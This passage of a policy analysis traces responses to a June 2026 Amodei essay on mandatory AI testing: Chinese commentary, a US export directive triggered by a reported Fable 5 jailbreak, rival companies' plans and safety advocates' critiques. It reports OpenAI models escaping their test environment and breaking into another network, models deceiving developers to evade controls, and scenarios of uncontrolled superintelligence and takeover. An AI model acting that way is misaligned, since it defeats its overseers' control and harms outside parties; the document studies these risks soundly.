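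Yao and Guo are more convincing about what happened next. The June order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate those users from the rest, so it switched the models off for everyone. Yao and Guo conclude that a company that moves closer to the state gets no exemption and can lose its foreign customers. This holds whatever Amodei's motives were. He writes that AI may reshape geopolitics even more than nuclear weapons did, so his company can't expect governments to treat it like an ordinary exporter.

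Nitta and Tanabe offer two causes for the order that are likelier than the essay: the administration's alarm at what the models could do, and the existing dispute over weapons.

### Chip controls and the later attacks

The TMTPost commentator of 17 June also questioned the coalition, asking who would supply its technology, whom it would shut out, whom it would treat as an enemy and who would profit. The site published a lightly edited Chinese translation of the essay below the commentary, with a warning that the ideas on an alliance and on semiconductor controls have a tinge of "unilateral protectionism" and do not represent a global consensus. The warning recommends cooperation under the United Nations, based on equal sovereignty, as the international mainstream. That is also the Chinese government's stated position.

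Amodei mentions the East India Company as a business that grew powerful enough to take on the features of a state. The TMTPost commentator turned this example against him, arguing that Silicon Valley is following the same path with computing power in place of gunboats. The commentator said its companies write their own safety standards, test their own models and now even design international alliances.

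The last item is a fair criticism, because a chief executive did publish a plan for an alliance of states. The complaint about self-testing is less fair to this essay, since Amodei proposed that someone else do the testing.

The commentary's claim that Amodei wants AI simulations to replace lengthy clinical trials is also an exaggeration. He lists only particular steps, such as choosing doses and testing toxicity on several animal species.

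On 13 June the pseudonymous blogger 暴走的大探 (2026) posted *Anthropic CEO达里奥·阿莫迪呼吁加强对华AI出口管制* on social media, a video about Amodei's call for tighter controls on exports to China. The caption reads "He's rattled", followed by three shrugging emojis. The blogger was reacting to an interview with Bloomberg and did not mention the essay, so the post is weak evidence of how anybody in China read the essay.

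The harsher attacks came later and had other targets. On 14 September, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), an article from the state-run Global Times carried by People's Daily Online, quoted an expert who called Amodei's rhetoric "hostile" and "groundless". The article was responding to an essay he had published two days earlier about the danger of a Chinese lead in AI, so it is not Beijing's answer to the June proposals. The June essay barely mentions China, which may be part of why the June commentary was calmer.

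By November, the share sale that Yao and Guo had written about had gone ahead. Phoenix's *Anthropic最大的风险，是阿莫代伊“德不配位”* (2026), a column on the Chinese portal ifeng, reported that Anthropic had priced its shares at $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The columnist accuses Amodei in the title of lacking the virtue his position requires, and argues that his policy demands keep coinciding with Anthropic's competitive interests and its founders' wealth. The column puts the company's lobbying spending at nearly $7 million from the start of 2025 to mid-2026.

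The writer also gives Amodei's side, saying that he went to Washington because one cautious company cannot slow the industry by itself if rivals keep releasing models quickly.

### Which parts of the essay travelled

The press in Japan and China reported the proposal for compulsory testing, as it had in the United States and Europe. Coverage differed most on the coalition and the chip controls, which few Western outlets had mentioned. In China, TMTPost attached a warning to that part of the essay, Yao and Guo based half their argument on it, and Yang and Xinzhiyuan left it out.

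Xinzhiyuan and TMTPost gave drug approval more space than most Western newsrooms did. Yao and Guo even mentioned the proposal on access to AI for people facing government action, although they narrowed it to "AI-enabled legal assistance".

These few articles don't show how whole countries read the essay, and the Chinese ones disagree with one another. Xinzhiyuan hailed a historic turn, Rongzhong Finance took the fear seriously, and Yao and Guo saw a strategy. ABC Color's reprint of the EFE report is not a guide to Latin American opinion either.

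## How did the US government and lawmakers respond?

In early June 2026 the Trump administration's position on testing AI models was much weaker than Amodei's, but far from the administration's original one. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and suggested that companies asking for regulation might only want to crush future competitors. By May 2026, after Mythos, officials were discussing formal government review of new models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, early access to their models. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose author discloses a fiancé at Anthropic, described the new mood as something like "a mild panic".

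The executive order of 2 June kept the review voluntary, and its defenders stressed its limits. The White House science office wrote on X that the government was not overseeing all new models, and that doing so would be "government overreach". David Sacks, a venture capitalist, said the order "expressly forbids the creation of a new licensing, preclearance, or permitting regime", as NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reported.

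NewsBusters called Sacks a White House AI adviser, which was out of date. Reuters had reported on 26 March that he was stepping down as the administration's AI and crypto czar to co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a committee of experts from industry and universities. He still had some influence in June, since he mentioned in his post that he had taken part in discussions about the order.

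### No direct reply to the essay

The White House, the federal agencies and members of Congress do not appear to have responded publicly to the essay. Sacks came closest on 11 June, when he repeated on X his old charge that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture and remarked on how many people now agreed with him, according to Newcomer. His post did not mention the essay.

Compulsory testing already had supporters in Congress, however. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, had criticised the 2 June order as only voluntary. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal had a Senate bill to create a Department of Energy programme that would assess the risks of advanced AI and inform federal oversight. Hawley called it "pretty modest" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026). These positions predate the essay, so they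 are not evidence that Amodei persuaded anybody.

### The directive of 12 June

On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, warned the White House that users could get round the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, and a person familiar with its discussions said that the administration had asked it for feedback. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), published by Politico, reports that senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, met on Friday to discuss the model and then spoke to Amodei in three calls. He failed to convince them that the bypass was specific and far less serious than a method that removed every safeguard.

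Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down its newest models, according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026). Amodei refused to withdraw them voluntarily, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to supply Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to anyone abroad or to foreigners inside the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed. Anthropic could not single out foreign users, so it switched both models off for everyone.

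Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger. Officials told Anthropic about a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company had watched a demonstration that found a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, and it said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Several officials agreed with much of this and told the New York Times that Amazon's document was misleading and that OpenAI's best model had the same abilities.

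Officials may have had other reasons for the restrictions. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one person who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that officials had considered export controls some weeks earlier because a South Korean telecommunications company had access to Mythos, but held off when Anthropic revoked that access. If such concerns played a part, Anthropic could be right about the jailbreak without having answered the government's whole case.

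### Was it legal?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. He cited the power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a second power covering items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), nobody had used such grounds before to require a worldwide licence covering every foreign person.

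It is also doubtful that anything was exported. Someone who uses Claude over the internet sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the model. The department had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.

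Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the government's reading "a considerable stretch". It suggests the government might reply that access leaks the technology bit by bit through distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained of Chinese laboratories doing this. But people can also work backwards, with difficulty, from a finished program to its source code, and the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country still exempt finished programs.

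Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court on 23 June to strike down the directive. On 26 June, Lutnick let selected American organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. On 30 June, he announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and Fable 5 returned the next day. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks.

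Trump had earlier softened his view of Anthropic. After meeting Amodei at the G7 summit, he told Axios that the company was not a national security threat now, "but a week ago, maybe" (quoted in Burg, 2026, *Trump Says He No Longer Views Anthropic as National Security Threat*).

### How the directive compared with Amodei's proposal

Amodei had asked that the government have the power to reverse the release of a dangerous frontier model. Two days later, it reversed such a release, but in a very different way than he had proposed.

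| | Amodei's proposal | The 12 June directive |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | A new law | Existing export controls, in a private letter |
| Companies covered | Developers of models above a compute threshold | Anthropic |
| Evidence | Tests by a qualified third party | Findings from Amazon and an unpublished government assessment |
| Risks | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, automated research | An unspecified national security concern, apparently about hacking |
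| Effect | The government blocks or reverses a release | Foreigners lose access, and in practice so does everyone |
| Protection against arbitrary use | Required, though the essay gives no details | 90 minutes' warning and no written explanation of the danger |

The evidence is the most awkward point of comparison for both Amodei and the government. Anthropic said the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations had helped test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before its release. The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department's own review had found no significant concerns. Anthropic had therefore already been through something like the testing Amodei wanted, and officials still acted on a later finding.

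Amodei's proposed law might not have prevented this, because officials would still make the final decision and he does not specify how serious a jailbreak must be before the risk becomes unacceptable. A statute would at least have required officials to justify their decision against a published standard, and a court could then have reviewed that decision.

On the night of the directive, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected that the directive was none of those things. It added that no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, and that applying the same standard to everyone would therefore stop nearly all new frontier models.

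Anthropic is convincing about the process. It is less convincing about the size of the risk, because it was defending its own product shortly before a share sale. Yao and Guo, in their analysis for Fudan University, observed that once a restriction threatened its business and reputation, Anthropic focused on showing how limited the problem was.

Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* soon linked Amodei's call for mandatory testing to the directive and argued that such improvisation was further evidence of the need for a stable regulatory system. It also pointed out that, under a presidential memorandum from the week before, no vendor should be able to disable AI that American forces depend on. The government had now made Anthropic cut off allied governments that relied on Mythos. Albergotti, writing for Semafor, compared the directive to a pause in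 AI development, which Anthropic had also discussed, and noted that the directive had come from an unlikely source.

Saunders, in *AIPolitics 21*, thinks the directive was not a reply to the essay: "The timing is coincidence." He argues that years of warnings had made Anthropic the easiest AI company for officials to see as a national security matter, but that the model's ability set off the letter. The reporting on Amazon's warning supports him on the timing.

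### Congress after the directive

The directive got a reaction from Congress that the essay had not. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate committee responsible for AI policy, said three days later that he knew only what the press had reported. *White House’s Anthropic move jolts Congress back into the AI debate* (2026), a news report reposted by the blog Simple News Channel, includes his colleagues' views.

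Some Democrats took the episode as an argument for mandatory review. Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked why companies could release models without testing if even this administration saw a security risk. Representative Josh Gottheimer said he would "certainly support" a bill for mandatory review. Elizabeth Warren wanted export controls on the chips that would let China build its own version of Anthropic, a measure close to another of Amodei's requests.

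Republicans were more cautious, but not hostile. Senator Todd Young said Congress should not simply trust private companies' judgment when the danger could be catastrophic, and that recent events could "conceivably" lead to a law on reviewing new models. Senator John Curtis said everybody was coming to accept some government oversight, but "we're still struggling with what that is".

Other members were more worried about the administration than about the models. Bennie Thompson, the top Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, complained that political appointees, not experts, were making the decisions. Senator Angus King, an independent, suspected that dislike of Anthropic had played a part. The House committee's Republican chair, Andrew Garbarino, said the administration was right to treat AI hacking as a security issue but did not want its response to put American companies at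 a disadvantage, according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order*.

The directive was a mixed result for Amodei. It made the lack of a legal process hard to ignore, but it also gave people who distrusted the administration a reason to oppose granting it a permanent blocking power. Platformer had already reported in May that critics feared officials would use licensing to censor "woke" models or extract favours from companies.

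On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what analysis his department had done and whether other companies should expect the same treatment. The four included Jay Obernolte, a leading Republican on AI. He and the Democrat Lori Trahan had their own plan for a federal AI law, which would preempt state laws but not require a review of frontier models. Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed that plan, because it opposed preemption without a strong federal law.

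At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, defended the directive. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He acknowledged that other departments had not reviewed it and said the rules did not require them to. Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked how the government could make the next company cooperate with a voluntary scheme. Kessler answered that companies now knew the government had tools "to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global (2026).

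After that answer, it is hard to see the scheme as entirely voluntary. A company may decline to share its model before release, but it knows what the government did to Anthropic. The administration had gained something close to a blocking power without asking Congress for one. Kessler also told the hearing that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

On 3 August, five Democratic senators, including Warner, came closest to Amodei's position. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), they told six senior officials that a proper process for evaluating frontier models "requires a statutory framework". They asked about public standards, a role for independent experts, and a way for companies to challenge the evidence and appeal. Amodei's call for protection against arbitrary decisions was only one clause long, and the senators' questions cover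 much of what that protection would involve.

The senators' letter does not mention Amodei's essay. They rely heavily on the competitive argument that customers may choose a Chinese model if they cannot predict when Washington will switch off an American one. The senators also had a newer safety incident to cite. In July, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI models had escaped their testing environment and broken into another company's network without instructions to do so.

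### From September to December

By mid-September the administration was responding to different appeals. Amodei had published another essay, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had said his company would welcome a slower pace of development. On 14 September Trump wrote that the only control AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Vance said the administration was concerned about the risks and wanted to "regulate smartly", but he voiced suspicion, much as he had in Paris, saying that AI companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had called for urgent action the day before, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026).

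Two weeks later the White House chose another voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

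The auditors bring American policy closer to the third-party evaluation Amodei wanted in June. But a voluntary accord cannot give the government legal power to stop a release, which was his main request.

The November midterm elections made an AI law more likely. In June, some Democrats were reluctant to legislate on AI while Republicans controlled Congress because they hoped for better terms after the elections. Democrats then won both houses and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but Trump would still have to sign it. Anthropic had been circulating a draft bill, which Politico published in October.

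On 30 November Amodei published another essay asking Congress to regulate AI. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), published the next day in the conservative magazine National Review, described "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" in its summary. That description referred to his later proposals. It would be too sweeping for Washington's response in June, because Sanders and Gottheimer had voiced support for mandatory review.

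## What did rival AI companies say?

OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, does not appear to have replied publicly to the June essay. It had published its own plan for a federal law eight days before the essay, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had spent that week lobbying Congress against the kind of power Amodei was about to request. Altman and Elon Musk responded to Amodei by name in September, but to a later essay that asked for something else.

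Most of what rival companies said about testing in 2026 is better evidence of their own positions than of what they thought of Amodei's.

### Before the essay: OpenAI's plan for tests without a veto

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, OpenAI asked Congress to make federal testing compulsory, even though any testing law would cover its main products, ChatGPT and the models behind it. The most capable models would need an evaluation by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before public release, but only once CAISI had the staff and equipment for it.

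CAISI would recommend fixes but would not "approve or block deployments". Developers would decide whether to deploy, then publish the findings and explain how they had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

If CAISI found that a new model gave real help to someone building a biological weapon, Amodei's proposal would let the government keep the model off the market, while OpenAI's would let the company release it as long as it published the finding and its response. The company might have to pay damages if people were badly hurt, because OpenAI does not ask for blanket immunity from liability. OpenAI's proposal would also require federal agencies to avoid frontier systems that had not had a recognised evaluation, but the rule depends only on whether an evaluation took place, so a developer would not necessarily lose its government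 customers over a bad result.

Altman took much the same message to Washington that week. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he urged lawmakers to reject proposals to require federal approval before a launch. He wanted them to fund testing at the Commerce Department instead, and to add scientists who understand hacking, biological weapons and national security. Stanciuc describes the visit as an attempt to keep President Trump's review voluntary. That doesn't quite fit OpenAI's published plan, which accepted compulsory tests in principle but not a requirement that models pass them.

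OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told Politico that the company was pleased with Trump's order but wanted CAISI to run the evaluations, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The order had given the National Security Agency a large role, but OpenAI already had a close relationship with CAISI.

There is a decent case for testing without a veto. OpenAI argues that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise rather than a single "gatekeeper", and the directive of 12 June soon showed how quickly officials could remove a product on disputed evidence. But the plan would leave each company to decide whether to release its own models, which fits badly with OpenAI's principle that representative government, "not private companies acting alone", should decide how society manages these risks.

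On 18 June, Khan (2026) examined OpenAI's plan closely in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan calls Anthropic's proposal "a sharply different answer" on blocking. Khan argues that because developers could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline, OpenAI's requirement would only be as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up. Congress might also override the state laws before CAISI was ready, leaving neither set of rules working.

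Khan finds it convenient for OpenAI that the plan limits "safety" to catastrophes and leaves out privacy, fraud and lost jobs. Amodei's testing rules are just as narrow, though he deals with jobs elsewhere in his essay.

### June and July: rival plans that did not answer Amodei

A week after the essay, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, attended a lunch with G7 leaders. Lehane said afterwards that countries and companies were "coalescing" around a forum on standards, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*. He hoped that such standards would help countries keep their access to frontier models. Washington had cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models days earlier, which made this a selling point. It also suited OpenAI, which had to reassure its customers abroad.

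Altman developed the idea in the Financial Times on 1 July. He proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reported. Governments would have some leverage, since they could deny access to those who broke the rules. But the proposal falls well short of giving an American agency the power to stop OpenAI from releasing a model.

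Google DeepMind came closer to Amodei's position. Its parent company, Google, sells the competing Gemini models and can easily afford to fund a regulator. Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded regulator of American stockbrokers. Companies would at first submit models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them to enter the US market.

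| | Amodei, 10 June | OpenAI, 2 June | Hassabis, 14 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a compute threshold | The "most capable", with no threshold given | Those that reach set scores on capability tests |
| Who tests | A government agency or authorised private bodies | CAISI | A body funded mostly by industry, under federal oversight |
| When tests become compulsory | From the start | Once CAISI has the capacity | Once the tests prove "effective and robust" |
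| If a model does badly | The government can block or reverse its release | The developer decides, and publishes the findings | No US release, once passing is compulsory |

Hassabis told Axios that setting up the body should take "months", ideally with work starting before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Bloomberg reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission would oversee it, and Fortune (2026) explained that no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to an industry regulator of this kind.

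Hassabis would use test results to choose which models to test, while Amodei would use a compute threshold. Hassabis's approach has the advantage of catching a model that reaches dangerous abilities with too little compute to meet Amodei's threshold. The drawback is that it would also cover a small company with one highly capable model, which Anthropic's framework would exempt. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the situation became serious enough. He proposed this two months before Amodei's essay on the subject.

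Hassabis does not mention Amodei's essay. Peers reports in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Hassabis's own proposal won praise from Altman, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and the Block co-founder Jack Dorsey. Nadella, whose company sells AI models through its cloud business, called it "important". Musk, whose company xAI sells the Grok models, also praised it. The proposal may have appealed partly because its first stage was voluntary.

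Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) concluded that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis agreed on a rough framework. They did agree on testing by outsiders, but the article greatly overstates their agreement on what should happen afterwards, and itself describes their disagreement further down. For a company planning a launch, a test that can keep a product off the market is very different from one that ends in a published report.

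Lehane (2026) returned to the subject on 15 July in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He credits Hassabis with "thoughtful ideas" but does not mention Amodei's essay, published five weeks earlier. He again asks for federal testing led by CAISI, along with independent audits and incident reports. He also warns against a "performative or virtue signaling approach" to state laws, but does not say whose approach he means.

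By the time Lehane wrote his post, the US government had also intervened over the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. He complained politely that officials were testing models before they had finished writing the rules, and he wanted a "consistent and repeatable" process. That intervention is a more likely reason than Amodei's essay for OpenAI's growing interest in a federal law.

Lehane found much to support in the draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. OpenAI was evidently willing to work with a bill that left out the compulsory evaluation that OpenAI's own plan included.

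Altman returned to Capitol Hill on 29 July and told reporters that he supported federal legislation and was "certainly" in favour of guardrails on AI and cybersecurity, but had not discussed particular bills with lawmakers. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg and Politico, adds that he did not commit to mandatory vetting of frontier models, saying only that the government must be able to test models with new levels of capability. Read strictly, this was weaker than OpenAI's plan of 2 June, though he may just have been careful in front of reporters.

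Altman had changed his position on tools for slowing AI development. The day before, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to build such tools internationally, for use if AI began to escape human control. Altman said that OpenAI researchers had helped to shape the petition. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that he had also talked to the White House about such tools and wanted the government to control them. He may have found an emergency brake on the whole industry easier to accept than approval for individual releases because the brake might never be used and would also stop OpenAI's competitors, while an approval process would apply to every major launch.

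### Chipmakers and open-weight models

The sharpest public disagreement with Anthropic that summer was about open-weight models. On 24 July Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, argued that open models give better tools to American developers and to people defending against hackers. Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies that train or run AI, so it benefits when there are more such companies. Huang also rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership".

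The signatories also defended distillation as a common training technique and asked policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. The programmer Simon Willison found only this part of the letter surprising, and noticed that Anthropic had not signed.

The letter was awkward for OpenAI because two days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported the company's own warnings about distillation. A spokesperson said OpenAI saw open models as part of "democratizing access", but within a national framework, which the company had not spelled out. OpenAI sells closed models and has an open one, so it has a commercial reason to keep both sides happy. Its warnings about distillation and its statement about open models are compatible if it objects only to rivals copying its models without permission.

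Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta wants to bring AI to the billions of people who use its apps, published his own essay on 28 July. He argued that making "personal superintelligence" widely available would protect against a future controlled by a few companies and governments. Amodei has nearly the opposite worry, that dangerous abilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them.

Huang's and Zuckerberg's arguments leave open whether the government should test a frontier model before release. A country could have many open models and still test the strongest ones first, and Hassabis, whose parent company signed the letter, would apply his tests to open and closed models alike. The main conflict with Amodei's proposal comes after release, because the power to reverse a deployment does little once people have downloaded the weights. Amodei replied to the letter on 27 July. He did not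 ask for a ban on open-weight models, but he repeated his call for mandatory safety testing and, as Quartz (2026) reported, asked for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on large-scale distillation.

Amazon invests in Anthropic and also sells its own AI models. Andy Jassy's warning about Claude Fable 5 concerned only that model's safeguards, so it is weak evidence of whether Amazon would support a testing law.

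### Replies to the September essay

On 12 September Amodei asked the leading developers to improve their models more slowly and to let outside teams check their safety work. Anthropic promised to give its outside evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings. Amodei also wanted the US government to grant a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that competitors could discuss safety.

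This time Amodei's rivals responded immediately. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Altman as writing, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Musk posted "Dario is right" without committing xAI to anything. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called this a rare moment of agreement between the major companies but noted that other forces were still pushing them to speed up.

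Late the next day Altman added that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework with "consistent safety requirements" and was "excited by ideas like independent auditors", ABC News reported. He saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting. He was offering to act before a law existed, not in place of one, though some headlines made this sound like impatience with Congress.

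OpenAI had begun writing "safety cases" before training runs that it expected to make its models much more capable, according to a second article by Constantin (2026). A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given purpose. Altman explained the change by saying that the industry's older safety policies dealt mainly with releasing finished models and neglected risks during development. Amodei's June proposal was also mostly about release, so OpenAI had gone further in this respect. But OpenAI writes the safety cases itself, and no regulator can reject them.

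Altman expressed support for Amodei's call for pacing, not for the June proposals. His position had changed a good deal on outside access and slowing down, but hardly at all on letting officials block a release.

Altman more or less confirmed this in October, a week after the White House accord. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports him saying that OpenAI and Anthropic still differed significantly on AI rules. He also rejected the view that a single company should control AI because of its dangers and distribute the benefits to everyone else, calling that "a completely unacceptable trade-off". If he meant Anthropic, he described the June essay poorly, since Amodei wants outsiders to test every large developer and asks for more checks on companies like his own. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that its proposed rules would apply only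 to frontier models, but this does not address Altman's complaint, because those are the models he worried one company would control.

### Were Anthropic's peers coming round?

In June Amodei wrote that he was encouraged to see Anthropic's peers adopt positions the company had held for years. The older positions he listed were support for transparency laws, export controls on chips and better data on AI's effects on jobs.

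In its plan, OpenAI supports him on the first two. It would base federal law on the three state acts that Anthropic had backed, and it asks policymakers to "strengthen export controls" and close loopholes. Its written position on chips is similar to Anthropic's, although in late July Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*, presented Anthropic as taking the harder line. According to the commentary *The Tides Turn*, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft's AI division also signed a joint letter to Congress about biological weapons in early June.

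The companies have not agreed on state laws. OpenAI wants Congress to override those on frontier safety, but its plan includes no blocking power, so it would not meet Anthropic's condition for preemption.

Amodei is very unlikely to have meant the power to block releases, because Anthropic had only just asked for it. Hassabis came closest to adopting it, five weeks later, but with a voluntary stage first. In July, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called Hassabis's framework "excellent" and made a more careful claim, writing that "everyone at the frontier of AI agrees" that third parties should test AI systems and help develop standards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did agree on that, but Clark did not claim that they agreed on who could block a release.

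## What did AI safety advocates and regulation scholars think of it?

Most of Amodei's competitors did not want officials to be able to stop a release, while some AI safety advocates objected that this power would come too late, because a model can do harm before it is released. Other advocates welcomed the proposals as a modest improvement. Scholars of regulation had been debating for some time an idea Amodei borrowed, in which private organisations test models under a government licence.

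### Restricting development

Alex Amadori works for ControlAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at practically everything and that no government could control. Amadori wrote in a thread on X that the essay did not address catastrophic risks. Amadori thinks governments must restrict the development of powerful AI, not only its deployment, and must do so worldwide.

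The reasoning is in Amadori's *The Three Filters*, a personal essay that came out a few hours before Amodei's. It assumes that whoever builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it could take over every other country with little loss to themselves and hold on to power for good. A government that believed this would see coming second as no better than being destroyed. Every competitor would then cut corners on safety, because any one shortcut probably won't cause a disaster and might win the race.

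Amadori expects this pressure to end in one of three ways: the losing side goes to war before its rival can finish, somebody builds an AI that nobody controls and it kills everyone as a side effect of whatever it is doing, or a small group controls the AI and rules the world permanently. Testing finished models would not prevent the war or the dictatorship. It might not do much to stop the uncontrolled AI either, if the company had rushed to build it and was already using it.

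Amadori argued that Amodei's coalition of democracies would change none of this. Its members would still be racing, so they would still cut corners, and a country that expected to lose would still have a reason to attack first. Amadori also complained that the essay ignores the risk of war altogether, which is nearly right. Amodei wants coalition members to defend one another, but he does not consider whether denying chips to a nuclear power might provoke it. The omission is worse because his own comparison of marines with medieval swordsmen would frighten a government that took it seriously.

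The weakest part of Amadori's argument is the confident claim that war would follow. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and neither it nor the Soviet Union attacked the other. Amadori could answer that a few early atomic bombs did not give anyone total control. But then governments would have to be convinced in advance that superintelligence would give someone total control, and know roughly who was winning the race to build it. *The Three Filters* explains why a government might reason this way but gives little evidence that any does.

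The remedy is also hard to carry out, as Amadori admits. Countries would agree to stop or slow progress towards superintelligence and monitor one another. If the monitoring didn't work, each would have the same reason to cheat as it now has to race. Anthropic had acknowledged a few days earlier that no system existed for verifying even a temporary pause. ControlAI and Amodei both want a coalition of countries, but ControlAI wants it to prevent superintelligence, while Amodei wants it to stay ahead in building powerful AI.

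### Models that never leave the company

A reader of Amadori's thread objected that Amodei had not ignored loss of control, which is one of the four risks that outsiders would have to test for under his proposal. The reader asked what Amodei had missed apart from models that a company uses only in-house. The reader's example was Agent-4 from the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, a fictional model that does research for its developer while secretly pursuing its own goals.

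Amadori replied in a hurry that this exception was the first thing Amodei had missed, and that he had also failed to address war and dictatorship. The complaint about dictatorship is unfair, since a whole part of the essay is about sudden seizures of power. But the essay's remedies look weak against the danger Amadori has in mind, because a ban on police drones would not restrain somebody who controlled a superintelligence.

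The exception matters because AI companies use their best models in their own research. A model that helps design its successor could do serious damage even if no customer ever uses it.

Amodei's essay discusses blocking only "release" and "deployment" and calls the tests "pre-release", so they might never cover a model that stays inside the company. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework goes further by requiring developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, covering any model they use internally that is substantially riskier than the ones they offer to customers. An outside evaluator would read the unredacted report and get access to the developer's most capable models. Developers would also have 15 days to tell the government if they discovered that a model had deceived them to get around their controls in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

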